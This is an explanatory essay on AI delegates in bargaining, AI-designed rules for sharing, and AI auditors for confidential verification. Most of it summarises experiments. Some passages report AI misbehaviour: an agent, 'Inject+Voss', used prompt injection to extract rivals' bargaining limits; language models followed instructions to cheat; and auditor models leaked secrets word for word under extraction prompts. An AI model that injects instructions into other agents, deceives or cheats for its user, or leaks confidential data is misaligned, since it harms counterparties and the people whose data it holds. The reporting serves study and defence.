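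The delegate then has to judge when to wake her. Suppose it estimates an 80 per cent chance that a deal is worth 10 to Mei, and a 20 per cent chance that it would leave her 30 worse off because of something she has not mentioned. Signing without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If it asks, she can refuse the bad deal, and the average rises to 8. It should therefore ask unless the interruption would be worse for her than losing 6. A delegate that overestimates how well it knows Mei will ask too rarely.

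### A contract for every nuisance

Some people hope that AI delegates will let neighbours, firms and even strangers use contracts to settle the side effects of what they do. The idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 paper *The Problem of Social Cost*. Suppose quiet afternoons are worth 30 a week to Mei, and drumming is worth 20 to Tom. If Tom has a right to play, Mei can pay him 25 to stop, which leaves each of them 5 better off. If Mei has a right to quiet, Tom would have to pay her at least 30 to play, which is more than the 20 it's worth to him, so he doesn't. The drumming stops in both cases, and the law determines only whether Mei has to pay Tom to stop.

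This works if bargaining costs nothing, which Coase knew was rarely true. If it takes 15 worth of time and awkwardness to reach a deal with a joint gain of 10, nobody will bother. Two AI delegates might reach the same deal for pennies. ARIA's idea of charging a delivery vehicle £0.02 for polluting a street also depends on deals being that cheap to make. Seb Krier applied the argument to AI agents in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but warn of new problems such as congestion.

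Even when bargaining is easy, the law has to define clearly who has which right, and somebody has to notice if Tom starts playing again. Mei also needs the money to pay him, however badly she needs the sleep. Tom still has a reason to exaggerate how much he loves the drums, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to software as much as to people. Paying for silence may even encourage someone else in the building to start playing an instrument in the hope of being paid to stop.

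Bargaining is harder when more people are involved. If ten neighbours each value quiet at 3 a week, they could together afford to pay Tom 25, but each would rather leave it to the other nine. This is the public-goods game again, and ten selfish delegates could quickly get stuck in it. Coase's argument is therefore most convincing when few people are involved, their rights are clear, and the main obstacle was the time and expense of bargaining.

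### 180,000 negotiations

A competition run from MIT in February 2025 tested what makes a good delegate. In it, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, published in the journal PNAS in 2026). Participants could practise by having agents haggle over a used lamp. In the final round, every agent met every other agent twice in each of three settings: the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The rental contract and job offer covered several issues, which allowed trades like the one in the shirt dispute. The agents held 180,098 negotiations over the whole competition.

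The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness and pushing for one's own interests). A set could score high on both. They then compared these ratings with how much the agent gained, how much the two sides gained together, how satisfied the other agent was and whether they reached a deal.

Warm agents gained more for themselves and created more joint gains, mainly because they reached more deals. Among negotiations that ended in agreement, warmth had no clear effect on joint gains, and in the contract negotiations warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents got better terms but reached deals less often. For example, an agent that closes 90 per cent of its negotiations for 50 points each would average 45 points per negotiation, while one that closes 60 per cent for 60 points each would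 average 36.

One participant in the competition told an agent called "The Art of the Deal" to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to gain much even for itself. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport and listen, then use everything it learned to get the most out of the deal. According to MIT Sloan, it did well on deals, its own gains, joint gains and the other side's satisfaction.

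In the transcripts, warm agents asked more questions, expressed more gratitude and used more positive language, all of which were associated with reaching a deal. But participants wrote their agents' instructions, so those who made their agents warm may also have been better at writing instructions. The negotiations were also one-off encounters between strangers, with imaginary stakes. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, who led the research, says warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to put up with rudeness.

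Some successful tactics would not work on a person. An agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening bid to their best and final one, and assured them that it would not see the answers. Some agents revealed their limits, and Inject+Voss then resisted any offer worse for it than those limits. This trick, called prompt injection, works because language models are built to follow instructions and may not check who wrote them. Inject+Voss was one of the best agents at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for the other side's satisfaction.

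The overall winner, "NegoMate", succeeded through preparation. Before each negotiation, its instructions made it work through its goals, how much each issue mattered and when it should walk away. Human negotiators have heard this advice for decades, but few would follow it carefully before each of nearly 400 negotiations. Vaccaro and colleagues also describe technical safeguards that kept an agent's reasoning hidden from its opponents. Such safeguards are essential when an agent knows the limits of what the person it represents would accept.

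### An adviser, a coach or a delegate?

People may not want to hand over the whole negotiation. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser suggests a move that the player can change. A coach comments on the player's own plan. A delegate moves for the player, who can read its reasons but can't stop the move.

The researchers recruited 324 people to trade coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. They analysed the 81 groups of three (243 people) in which everyone finished. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the others privately accepted or declined. Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help available. Players decided on every turn whether to use it, and nobody could see who had.

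In an earlier experiment, 72 groups without AI achieved about 54 per cent of the possible joint gains. Access to the delegate was associated with an increase of 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser. A difference as large as the delegate's would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Correcting for the testing of three kinds of help raises that figure to 10 per cent, so the evidence is only suggestive.

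The average individual gain of 2.8 points, which Zhu and colleagues find somewhat encouraging, is the group's gain of 8.4 points divided among three players, so it adds no new evidence. The researchers also estimate that players who used the delegate at least once gained 4.3 points. They get this figure by dividing 2.8 by the 65 per cent of players who did so, which assumes that the whole benefit went to users. But players who never used the delegate to make an offer did slightly better in those games than players who did.

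Even so, only 19 per cent of players said they would choose the delegate for another game, while 44 per cent preferred the adviser, 15 per cent preferred the coach, and 21 per cent wanted no AI at all. Players who preferred the adviser often mentioned control. The researchers had deliberately not told the players that the AI did better than people on average, so they had little reason to trust it with their money.

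Zhu and colleagues think the adviser and coach helped less because people filtered out good ideas. Players changed 29 per cent of the offers the adviser drafted, more often making them smaller than larger. Only 31 per cent changed their offer after hearing from the coach. People tended to prefer small, even swaps, which feel fair but leave gains unclaimed.

But the filter can't be the whole explanation. Players completed 158 AI-assisted trades in the adviser games and 160 in the delegate games, with similar average joint gains of 3.20 and 3.29. The gap was larger for trades that people proposed without help, which averaged 2.68 in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games. The delegates' bold offers may have raised everyone's expectations. Or good players may have accepted the adviser's help but refused to hand control to a delegate, which would raise the average for unassisted trades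 in the delegate games. The AI also took more than 10 of the 60 seconds allowed for each offer, which left players less time to think about its advice.

One compromise would be a delegate that announces its move and waits briefly for a veto. This might reassure people without inviting them to rewrite every offer, though anyone who checks every move would lose much of the convenience. It may also be worth keeping the even swaps that people like when the two sides will deal with each other for years, as Mei and Tom will because they meet on the stairs.

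### Arguing on someone's behalf

It can be hard to tell whether an AI agent has represented its user well in a public debate, whereas someone whose agent buys something can at least see the price. The web platform Habermolt sends agents into debates to choose a statement meant to represent everyone taking part. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written profile of them. It looks for new debates as often as the user has asked it to and joins those where it judges that it has enough information about the user. It writes an opinion, ranks other agents' proposed group statements and may add its own. The software then picks the winner using the Schulze method and recalculates the result whenever somebody joins or makes a change.

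Agents let a user take part in far more debates, but the opinions they write may not be distinctively the user's. *Habermolt* measured how similar the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. The average was 0.745 when agents wrote from their general profiles, and 0.649 when they had first interviewed the user about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The model may have filled gaps in its information about users with its own usual answer.

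Only 33 opinions followed an interview on the topic, and 766 did not. The people who were interviewed may also have had more unusual views to begin with. More similar opinions could still be accurate, and the platform did not ask users to write their own for comparison.

Users can correct their agent, but only eight of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by Habermolt had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. A weekly email shows each user the action that another AI rates as most likely to misrepresent them. Correcting the profile changes how the agent behaves in future debates, but its earlier opinions stay as they were until the user finds and changes each one.

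The platform's winning statements were also vague. Two AI judges gave them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easy they were to act on. Statements from a single model that read all the opinions and was told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The developers think specific statements represent people less well, but only one of their two judges usually rated the specific version as less representative of the agents than a plain summary. The other usually rated it as more representative.

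### Do people cooperate more through a machine?

Even when an AI agent follows a person's wishes perfectly, that person may instruct it to act differently from how they would act themselves. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, tested this with a game that resembles action on climate change. Each of six players starts with 40 units and gives 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group gives at least 120 in total, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90 per cent chance that they all lose everything.

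If every player gives 2 each round, the group meets the target exactly and each player keeps 20. When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups succeeded. When they chose one of five simple programs to play for them, 13 of 15 did, and when they set up their own program, 7 of 8 did. Groups using programs succeeded more often, but the samples were small, and chance alone would produce a gap like that between 8 of 12 and 13 of 15 about a third of the time. In groups that mixed people with programs taken from earlier successful groups, 11 of 16 succeeded, about the same rate as people alone. Players also wrongly believed that the programs gave less than people did.

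The researchers think a delegate can act as a commitment device, because people choose it while thinking about the group's goal, before anyone has annoyed them, and can't change it during the game. The machine itself may matter little. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe work by de Melo, who found that people behaved more fairly when they acted through machines, but also when they only had to state in advance what they would do in every situation.

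Commitment has a drawback, as the team found in a larger experiment with 115 groups of four. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), each group had to give a total of 80 or face a 50 per cent risk of losing everything. When players could give only 0, 2 or 4 per round, groups that delegated gave more than groups that played for themselves, but were no more likely to succeed. The delegating groups gave an average of 92 in the first game. After they had a chance to reprogram their agents, the average in the second game was almost exactly 80, but the totals varied widely, so some groups still gave too much while others missed the target.

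When players could give any whole number of units from 0 to 4, 91 per cent of groups playing for themselves succeeded, and groups that delegated to programs did significantly worse. A person who sees that the group is three units short can add three, but the programs could respond to the running total only in ways their owners had planned.

Delegation can also make it easier to cheat. In experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues reported in Nature in 2025, people could earn more by lying, for example about a die roll. They asked for more cheating when they could give a machine a general goal, or let it learn from examples they selected, than when they had to specify what it should do. Language models were also far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Warnings that specifically forbade the cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate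 it.

Computer simulations by Christoph Adami's group at Michigan State University seem to give a bleaker result. In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (2024), AI agents replace some players in a public-goods game, and higher-earning strategies spread over thousands of generations. When the agents always cooperated, the human players did not become more generous. When each player could set how often the nearby agents cooperated, the players evolved to keep their own money and make the agents contribute, according to The Brighter Side's *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society*.

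A third policy, in which each agent copied the player next to it and contributed only if that player did, worked better. Suppose five players can each put 1 unit into a pot that the game triples and divides equally. A player who contributes gets back only 0.60 of her own unit, so she does better by keeping it. If one of the other four is an agent that copies her, her decision adds 2 units to the pot instead of 1, and she gets back 1.20. If all four copy her, she gets back 3, and the dilemma disappears. Copying requires agents to observe people accurately, which was an assumption in the simulations.

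These findings differ partly because the agents spend different people's money. In Adami's simulations, players make agents contribute because the players don't have to pay for it. In the collective-risk experiments, the delegate spends its principal's money, and a principal who tells it to give nothing puts her remaining money at risk. Mei and Tom's delegates would be closer to the delegates in the experiments, since each signs deals that its principal has to keep.

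The experiments also differ in the instructions people give. Choosing a fixed contribution in advance makes a person confront what she is doing, while telling a machine to aim for profit lets her avoid it. People in the die-roll experiments could profit from cheating without anyone else's help, whereas players in the collective-risk game needed the group to reach its target. Delegating a shared problem could therefore make people more cooperative if they give clear, binding instructions, and less cooperative if they give a vague order to get the best result. No experiment has yet varied all of these features together.

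### When one side has the better agent

If Tom can afford a better agent than Mei can, she may get a worse deal even though both agents are loyal. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated consumer markets where both buyers and sellers used language models, and found that different models got significantly different results for their users. Some models also overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. In the MIT competition, people's instructions alone produced large differences in results.

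A specialist program may have a further advantage. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built statistical programs under identical conditions. The statistical programs made aggressive proposals that other players often rejected, but they still gained the most. People and language models gained similar amounts. A large firm that bargains every day could afford to build such a program, while most of its customers would probably use a general-purpose model.

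Language models may also misjudge how strong a bargaining position the person they represent has. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators, including in six scenarios where one side had more power. People adapted to the situation, but the models took extreme positions within the range of possible deals regardless of their leverage. This could hurt someone who badly needs a deal, because an agent that holds out for the best terms may lose it.

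The chip-trading experiment is more reassuring. Players who could use the AI delegate but made all their own offers averaged 21.8% of the group's possible gains each, compared with 20.1% for those who used it and 17.9% for players in the earlier experiment without AI. The delegates don't seem to have exploited the players who bargained for themselves. However, all three players could use the same AI whenever they liked, and the ones who declined may have been better bargainers.

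A weaker delegate may get its user a smaller share of the joint gains without reducing the total. Suppose Ada would sell her bicycle for as little as 100 and Ben would pay up to 160. Ben's delegate tricks Ada's into revealing her limit, then offers 101 instead of the 130 that a neutral mediator might have proposed. The sale still creates a gain of 60, but Ben gets 59 of it. Ada sees only that her delegate sold the bicycle for slightly more than her limit, so she may well use that delegate again.

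## Can AI design better rules for sharing and cooperation?

Ada might have got more for her bicycle under different rules. Suppose Ben would pay up to 160 for it and Cleo up to 140. If each makes one sealed offer and the winner pays their own offer, Ben will try to beat Cleo by as little as possible. If he guesses too low, Cleo gets the bicycle even though Ben would have paid more. But if the winner pays the loser's offer, Ben can safely offer 160. He wins and pays 140, and he could not have paid less by lying, because his own offer never sets his price.

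In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) use this kind of auction to introduce mechanism design, in which economists start from a result they want and look for rules that will produce it. Economists can prove which rules are best only in fairly simple cases. Even the problem of how best to sell two items to two bidders is only partly solved, and people often don't behave as the proofs assume.

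AI researchers have therefore started to search for rules by trial and error. They record how people play a game and train programs to imitate them. Another program tries out rules on these simulated players and keeps adjusting the rules to achieve a chosen goal, such as higher total earnings. The researchers then test the finished rule on new people.

### Rich players, poor players and a shared pot

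The best-known example is Democratic AI, which Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) describe in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. The DeepMind team studied how to share out a common pot in a public-goods game with four players. One player received 10 coins every round, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. All four chose how much to put into the pot, which grew by 60 per cent before it was shared out.

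Suppose there are only two players. The rich one gives 5 of her 10 coins and the poor one gives both of his 2. This makes a pot of 7, which then grows to 11.2. The table shows three ways to divide it.

| Rule | Rich player receives | Poor player receives | Rich player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 5.6 | 5.6 | 10.6 |
| Payment by amount given | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 |
| Payment by share of endowment given | 3.7 | 7.5 | 8.7 |

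The researchers call these rules strict egalitarian, libertarian and liberal egalitarian. The liberal egalitarian rule compares what each person gave with what they had. The poor player gave everything and the rich player gave half, so the poor player gets twice as much. But the rich player ends with 8.7 coins when she could have kept all 10, and in this example she would lose by giving any amount.

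Koster and colleagues saw similar problems when 756 people played the full game. With an equal split, contributions fell over time, as they usually do in public-goods games. Paying players according to the amount they gave encouraged giving but left them very unequal. When payment depended on the share of their endowment they gave, the poorer players quickly learned to give more, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat, so there was less to share.

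### A rule that could win a vote

The researchers wanted a rule that players would vote for. They trained simulated players on data from roughly 4,000 earlier participants and had them vote by a simple formula, based on how much each rule had paid them relative to their endowment. A player who is indifferent between two rules has a 50 per cent chance of voting for either. If one rule pays an extra coin over the whole game, the chance of voting for it rises to 67 per cent for a player who gets 2 coins a round, but only to 53 per cent for a player who gets 10. Poorer players also outnumbered rich ones three to one, so favouring them was a good way for a program to win votes.

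The program that designed the rule divided the pot based on how much each player had and gave in the current round. After the program was trained, 2,508 new people played ten rounds under its rule and ten under one of the three rival rules, then voted for the one they wanted to play under again. If three of the four players voted for a rule, it had a 75 per cent chance of being used in the final rounds, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

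The AI's rule won 66.2 per cent of votes against an equal split, 60.8 per cent against payment by amount and 54.5 per cent against payment by share of endowment. The last result depended on how unequal the players were. When the poorer players had only 2 or 4 coins, the AI's rule got 47.4 per cent, which was not reliably different from half.

The learned rule mostly paid players according to the share of their endowment they contributed, but those who gave less than about half got back almost nothing. This meant a rich player couldn't contribute a token amount and collect a return on it. Koster and colleagues gave the program no memory, partly so that people could describe its rule in words.

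To test whether people could do as well as the AI, the researchers trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the pot and paid them £2 for each vote they won. When 244 new players compared these human referees with the AI, 62.4 per cent voted for the AI. The referees were more reluctant than the AI to give the rich player a low payout, and they did too little to reward poorer players who gave a large share of what they had. The referees had much less practice than the AI, but they also had a lifetime's experience of what people consider fair.

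### Popular with whom?

A rule that maximises votes could let a majority exploit everyone else. Something close to this happened when the researchers trained another designer on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, its rule paid the pot mainly to the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. But when real people played under this rule, the rich players soon stopped giving, which left less for everybody. Of 736 participants, 57.2 per cent preferred the rule from the designer trained on imitations of real people.

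The rich player's ability to stop contributing protected her from the majority, but a minority with nothing to withhold would lack that protection. If a town trained a program to find the most popular site for each new waste tip, it might put them all beside the same small neighbourhood. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest building protection for minorities into the program's goal, much as constitutions protect them in law.

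Requiring everybody's consent may not be enough either. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Everyone was human, but the researchers told players that some opponents were AI. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18 per cent less per round, and they earned less even when all three players had accepted the deal. Any two players could reach an agreement without the third, which may explain why someone would accept a poor offer. Anyone judging a rule by its approval rating should therefore also look at who gets what and what would happen to people who refused.

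### Keeping a common pool alive

The 2022 game started each round with new coins, so greed in one round didn't reduce what players had in the next. Overusing a fishery or forest, by contrast, can leave less for later. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied a pool that players could use up.

The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, a manager hands out some of it to four players, who each decide how much to return and keep the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40 per cent. If the manager hands out 140 and the players return 100, the pool gets its 140 back and the players keep 40 between them, and they can repeat this round indefinitely. But a player who receives 35 and returns nothing keeps 35 instead of 10, while the pool ends the round 35 units lower. The game ends if the pool reaches zero.

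The researchers first tried simple managers with real people. When the manager gave everyone an equal share, people could free ride without being singled out, and only 5 per cent of games lasted 40 rounds. When the manager gave people shares in proportion to what they had last returned, 60 per cent lasted that long, but never with all four players still taking part. Anyone who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, so they could never start returning again.

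An AI manager was trained to maximise the total that players kept. Its groups kept about 150 per cent more than groups under proportional payment, and the result was more equal. In 65 per cent of its games the pool lasted to the end, and in more than half of those all four players were still active. The experiment had 40 groups under each manager.

The AI was strict when the pool was low and shared more equally when it was full. If players returned nothing, it typically cut them off for one to five rounds, then tempted them back with a generous offer. This penalized free riding without excluding a player for good over one mistake.

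Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitated this behaviour. If the pool holds R units, the manager divides a fraction (R/200)<sup>22</sup> of it equally and the rest in proportion to what people last returned. When the pool is full, at 200 units, the manager shares everything equally. The equal part falls to about 32 per cent at 190 units and about 10 per cent at 180. The simple rule earned players about as much as the AI did and distributed it more equally. A retrained AI later earned players more than the simple rule did, but again distributed it less equally.

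Players clearly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. But the researchers had explained how the rule worked, and had told players under the AI only that the manager wanted everyone to earn as much as possible. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the preference came from the rule itself and how much from the explanation. Still, a council could debate and amend a rule like this without handing control to the AI that inspired it.

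### Changing who plays with whom

A planner can also change people's connections instead of their payoffs. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) put 1,024 people into 64 networks to play a public-goods game. In some networks, simple bots that had information only about their own part of the network intervened in people's choice of partners. Cooperation rose from 60.4 per cent at the start to 79.4 per cent at the end. This worked better than adding bots that just played the game.

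Bots like these can work by helping cooperators avoid free riders, who then have fewer people to exploit. But this may also leave free riders with no cooperators to learn from. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI planner that recommended which links people should make or break. It learned to move free riders into small, highly cooperative neighbourhoods instead of isolating them. This may work because many people give more when those around them do.

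Groups with the planner finished with 77.7 per cent cooperation, compared with 42.8 per cent in groups whose links never changed. There were only 13 groups with the planner and 11 without it. Part of the difference may also come from allowing partner changes at all, whoever recommends them.

In an earlier experiment, which Shirado and Christakis reported in Nature in 2017, bots helped with pure coordination. People in a network each had to choose a colour different from their neighbours', and groups solved the puzzle faster when a few centrally placed bots sometimes chose at random.

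Random moves can help a group coordinate. Suppose four people in a line must each choose red or blue so that no neighbours match, and they have chosen red, blue, blue, red. The middle two clash, but neither has a reason to switch, because each would then clash with their other neighbour. If the third player is a bot that randomly switches to red, it now clashes with the fourth player instead, who can solve the puzzle by switching to blue. Randomness would help much less in a prisoner's dilemma, where people already know which move would help the group but have reasons not to make it.

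*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) combines networks with shared resources. Each member of the network is also a local pool that others draw on, and the planner can influence people only by how it allocates resources. This is closer to a river system or a set of neighbouring fisheries, where one person's overuse harms some people but not others.

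### When simulated players mislead

All of this depends on simulated players behaving like real ones. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the AI Economist, a program that set taxes to raise both output and equality in a simulated world where agents gathered materials and built houses. It chose tax rates above 50 per cent for everyone and up to 80 per cent for people on lower incomes, a policy that few real voters would accept.

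Designers also need to know how people will behave under a new rule, but they can only record behaviour under existing ones. The common-pool study is somewhat encouraging, because its simulated players correctly predicted how people would respond to the simple rule before anyone had played under it. But that rule was fairly similar to ones people had already tried. Simulated players that imitate past behaviour may fail to predict people's responses when a new rule changes everyone's behaviour at once, much as people suddenly had more reason to buy a telephone when enough others owned one.

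HCMD-zero, a method Tacchetti and colleagues also describe, deals with this by going back to people repeatedly. It begins with a random way of dividing the pot. People vote for one of two runs, researchers train simulated players on those people's choices, and a program uses the simulated players to improve the rule. New people then try the improved version. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules that people had designed.

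But people who know that their behaviour will shape the rule have a reason to change how they behave. If a council records how much water farmers use before it sets their quotas, they may use more than they need in the hope of getting a larger quota. Neither the learned rules nor the process of learning them is guaranteed to prevent this.

### Finding the loopholes in a charter

People often exploit rules in ways the designers never expected, and a simulation can sometimes reveal how. In the AI Economist simulation, the agents learned to reduce their tax by moving income from one year to another, without being taught to.

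Forethought's charter tech would look for such loopholes. The software would turn a charter or treaty into a map of who may do what, whose approval they need, and how anyone can appeal. It would compare this map with known kinds of failure, such as one person controlling the agenda, and run simulations in which some agents try to abuse the rules. It would explain the problems it found and suggest safer wording that keeps the original intent.

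Suppose a housing cooperative has 100 members, and its charter lets a simple majority change any rule at a meeting of at least 20 people, with one day's notice. Eleven members could call a meeting during the summer holidays and vote themselves the best flats once nine others arrived. The software might suggest longer notice and a second vote a month later, but it could also give those 11 members the idea of exploiting the rules. Forethought recognises that the same analysis could help somebody take over a company or plan a coup, and wants access to be widespread so that defenders can find the weaknesses too.

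Forethought offers this as a design sketch, without test results. It suggests starting with open-source software projects and online organisations that change their rules often, so that developers can compare predictions with what happens. For a fair test, developers should record the predictions before each rule change and count false alarms as well as successes. They should also ask experienced lawyers to examine the same charters, since many of them would spot the problem with the summer meeting.

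### Small stakes and real rules

Participants in the Democratic AI experiments earned up to £8 for 20 to 30 minutes. They were made rich or poor at random, and a rich player could do little about a rule she disliked except stop giving. A real taxpayer may believe she has earned her income, and she can hire an accountant, move abroad or campaign against the government. The experiments are still useful because players faced a real conflict over money, but the stakes were too small to show much about how people would respond to a rule that affected their homes or pensions.

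The players also didn't know that an AI had designed one of the rules. People who knew might trust the rule less, or more if they thought the problem was too complicated for a person. Voting after ten rounds leaves out most of what makes public rules legitimate, including debate, representatives who answer for their decisions, and a chance to change the rule later.

Tacchetti and colleagues think the field is largely at the proof-of-concept stage. The researchers who studied common-pool resources suggest trying AI-learned rules where experiments are safe, such as in managing amusement park queues or rewarding contributors to an online community.

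## Can AI make promises checkable and disputes cheap to settle?

Even a well-designed rule achieves little if people can break it unnoticed. Suppose a builder promises to use fireproof cladding but could save 10 by fitting a cheaper kind. If her client finds out, she loses 40 in penalties and future work. Cheating pays unless the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss of 40, exceeds the gain of 10, so the chance has to be above 25 per cent. If she also has to replace the cladding when caught, she keeps the 10 only when she gets away with it, and any chance above 20 per cent is enough to deter her.

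In principle, a large enough penalty can make up for weak detection. If she stood to lose 1,000, a detection rate just above 1 per cent would deter her. But a small builder may not have 1,000 to lose, and few people would sign a contract with such a penalty if the inspector might be wrong. AI could help by lowering the cost of checks, so that clients can afford more of them, and the cost of imposing the penalty when somebody breaks a promise.

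### Two wrong flags in three

Suppose an AI checks 1,000 buildings, and 1 per cent of them have the wrong cladding. It detects 95 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the compliant buildings. On average, it catches 9.5 of the 10 violations but also flags 19.8 of the 990 compliant buildings. About two flags in three are therefore wrong, even though the tool seems accurate. If 10 per cent of the buildings had the wrong cladding, only about one flag in six would be wrong.

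False alarms also weaken the reason to be honest. If the client punishes everyone the tool flags, a builder is deterred only by the extra risk of being flagged when she cheats. With a poor tool that flags 60 per cent of cheats and 40 per cent of honest builders, cheating raises that risk by only 20 percentage points. If she loses 40 when punished, cheating adds 8 to her expected loss, which is less than the 10 she saves.

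A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about 9 correct flags and 0.4 wrong ones remain. But a second copy of the same model may well repeat the first one's mistakes, so it would be better to send a human inspector to the 29 flagged buildings, which is still 971 fewer than visiting them all.

### Checking a secret

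Anyone can check cladding by taking a sample, but many promises concern things that people have good reason to hide. For example, a supermarket may want to confirm that a clothing supplier's factories pay a living wage, while the supplier fears that the supermarket will buy directly from the factories if it learns their names.

Confidential verification could answer the supermarket's question without revealing the names. The supermarket and the supplier first agree on the questions, the AI auditor and the form of its answer. The supplier then gives the auditor access to payrolls and contracts inside a sealed computer system. The auditor searches them and asks for anything that seems missing, such as the records of a factory that appears in the shipping documents but not in the payroll. It then reports its conclusion and how complete its access was, and the system deletes the data and the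 auditor's notes.

In 2020 Andrew Trask and colleagues described the general aim as structured transparency, or controlling who can learn what, and for which purpose. They distinguished five requirements, and all five apply to the supermarket's case. Nobody should see the payrolls during the check, and nobody should be able to work them out from the answer. The supermarket needs to know that the payrolls are genuine and that the agreed program produced the answer. Neither company should be able to change the questions on its own.

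The supermarket can learn a lot from yes-or-no answers if it is allowed to keep asking, since twenty well-chosen questions are enough to single out one record among a million. The companies therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers.

### A trusted model or a mathematical proof?

Cryptographers have worked for decades on making promises checkable. Secure multi-party computation lets several people calculate a result from their combined data without showing one another what they contributed. A zero-knowledge proof lets one person prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Both methods' guarantees come from mathematics, so nobody has to trust an auditor.

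However, both methods need an exact specification of the calculation. Two companies can easily use them to count the age groups their customers have in common, but a question like "Does this factory treat its workers decently?" is much harder to turn into a formula. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model as the trusted third party for such questions. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores passwords unencrypted. The two agree on a model and a prompt, and the model reads the company's code and can answer only YES or NO.

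Such a system must meet three conditions. The model must keep no memory of what it has read. The system must strictly control what goes in and out, in a way that users can verify. The model must also be good enough at the task for everyone involved to accept its answers. Shumailov and colleagues concede that the resulting guarantees are weaker than cryptographic ones, and that today's technology meets all three only partly.

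Their test illustrates the third condition. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small, older model, to check whether solutions to a colouring puzzle were valid. When it approved a solution it was right 83 per cent of the time, but it approved only 14 per cent of the valid ones, and its overall accuracy was 35 per cent. It succeeded more often at writing a program to do the checking. A sensible auditor would therefore use a language model to interpret contracts and messages, and leave the arithmetic to ordinary software or a cryptographic proof.

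Another weakness of proofs is that they cover only what somebody thought to ask about. *NDAI Agreements*, a 2025 economics paper, gives the example of a buyer who demands proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel. He gets a valid proof, pays, and discovers that he has bought an elephant. An auditor that had inspected the product could have told him what it was before he paid.

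### What the sealed computer can and cannot prove

An AI auditor has to run where neither company can watch it. Most proposals use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program is running. The companies then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the engineers responsible for keeping attackers out. Attackers can sometimes infer secrets from how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses.

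Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working prototype on such hardware. Two banks could use such a system to compare lists of suspicious accounts and learn which kinds of fraud they have in common, without naming any customers. The hardware alone did not prevent leaks. When the researchers sent questions designed to extract secrets, models without added defences revealed confidential details word for word in 49 to 100 per cent of their answers. The researchers cut this to between 0 and 4 per cent by training the models to resist such questions and adding a second model that checked each answer and had it rewritten if necessary.

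A leak rate of 2 per cent is still a problem if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. The tests also covered only details that the researchers had marked as sensitive in advance. The researchers checked for paraphrased secrets with Qwen3-8B, the same model that screened the answers, so the check may have missed the same leaks as the screening. The study did not cover attacks on the hardware.

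The models were also too inaccurate to settle anything important. When asked which categories several private lists shared, the protected models scored between 0.64 and 0.69, where 1 is a perfect answer. Larger models would probably do better than these small ones. Speed was less of an obstacle. A normal answer took 10 to 12 seconds, including the check for leaks, whereas Duddu and He cite a cryptographic method that takes about five minutes to produce one token, roughly a short word.

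Searching a large archive is slower because the choice of which records to open can reveal what somebody asked. To prevent this, the prototype reads every record for every search, which Duddu and He consider impractical beyond about 100,000 records.

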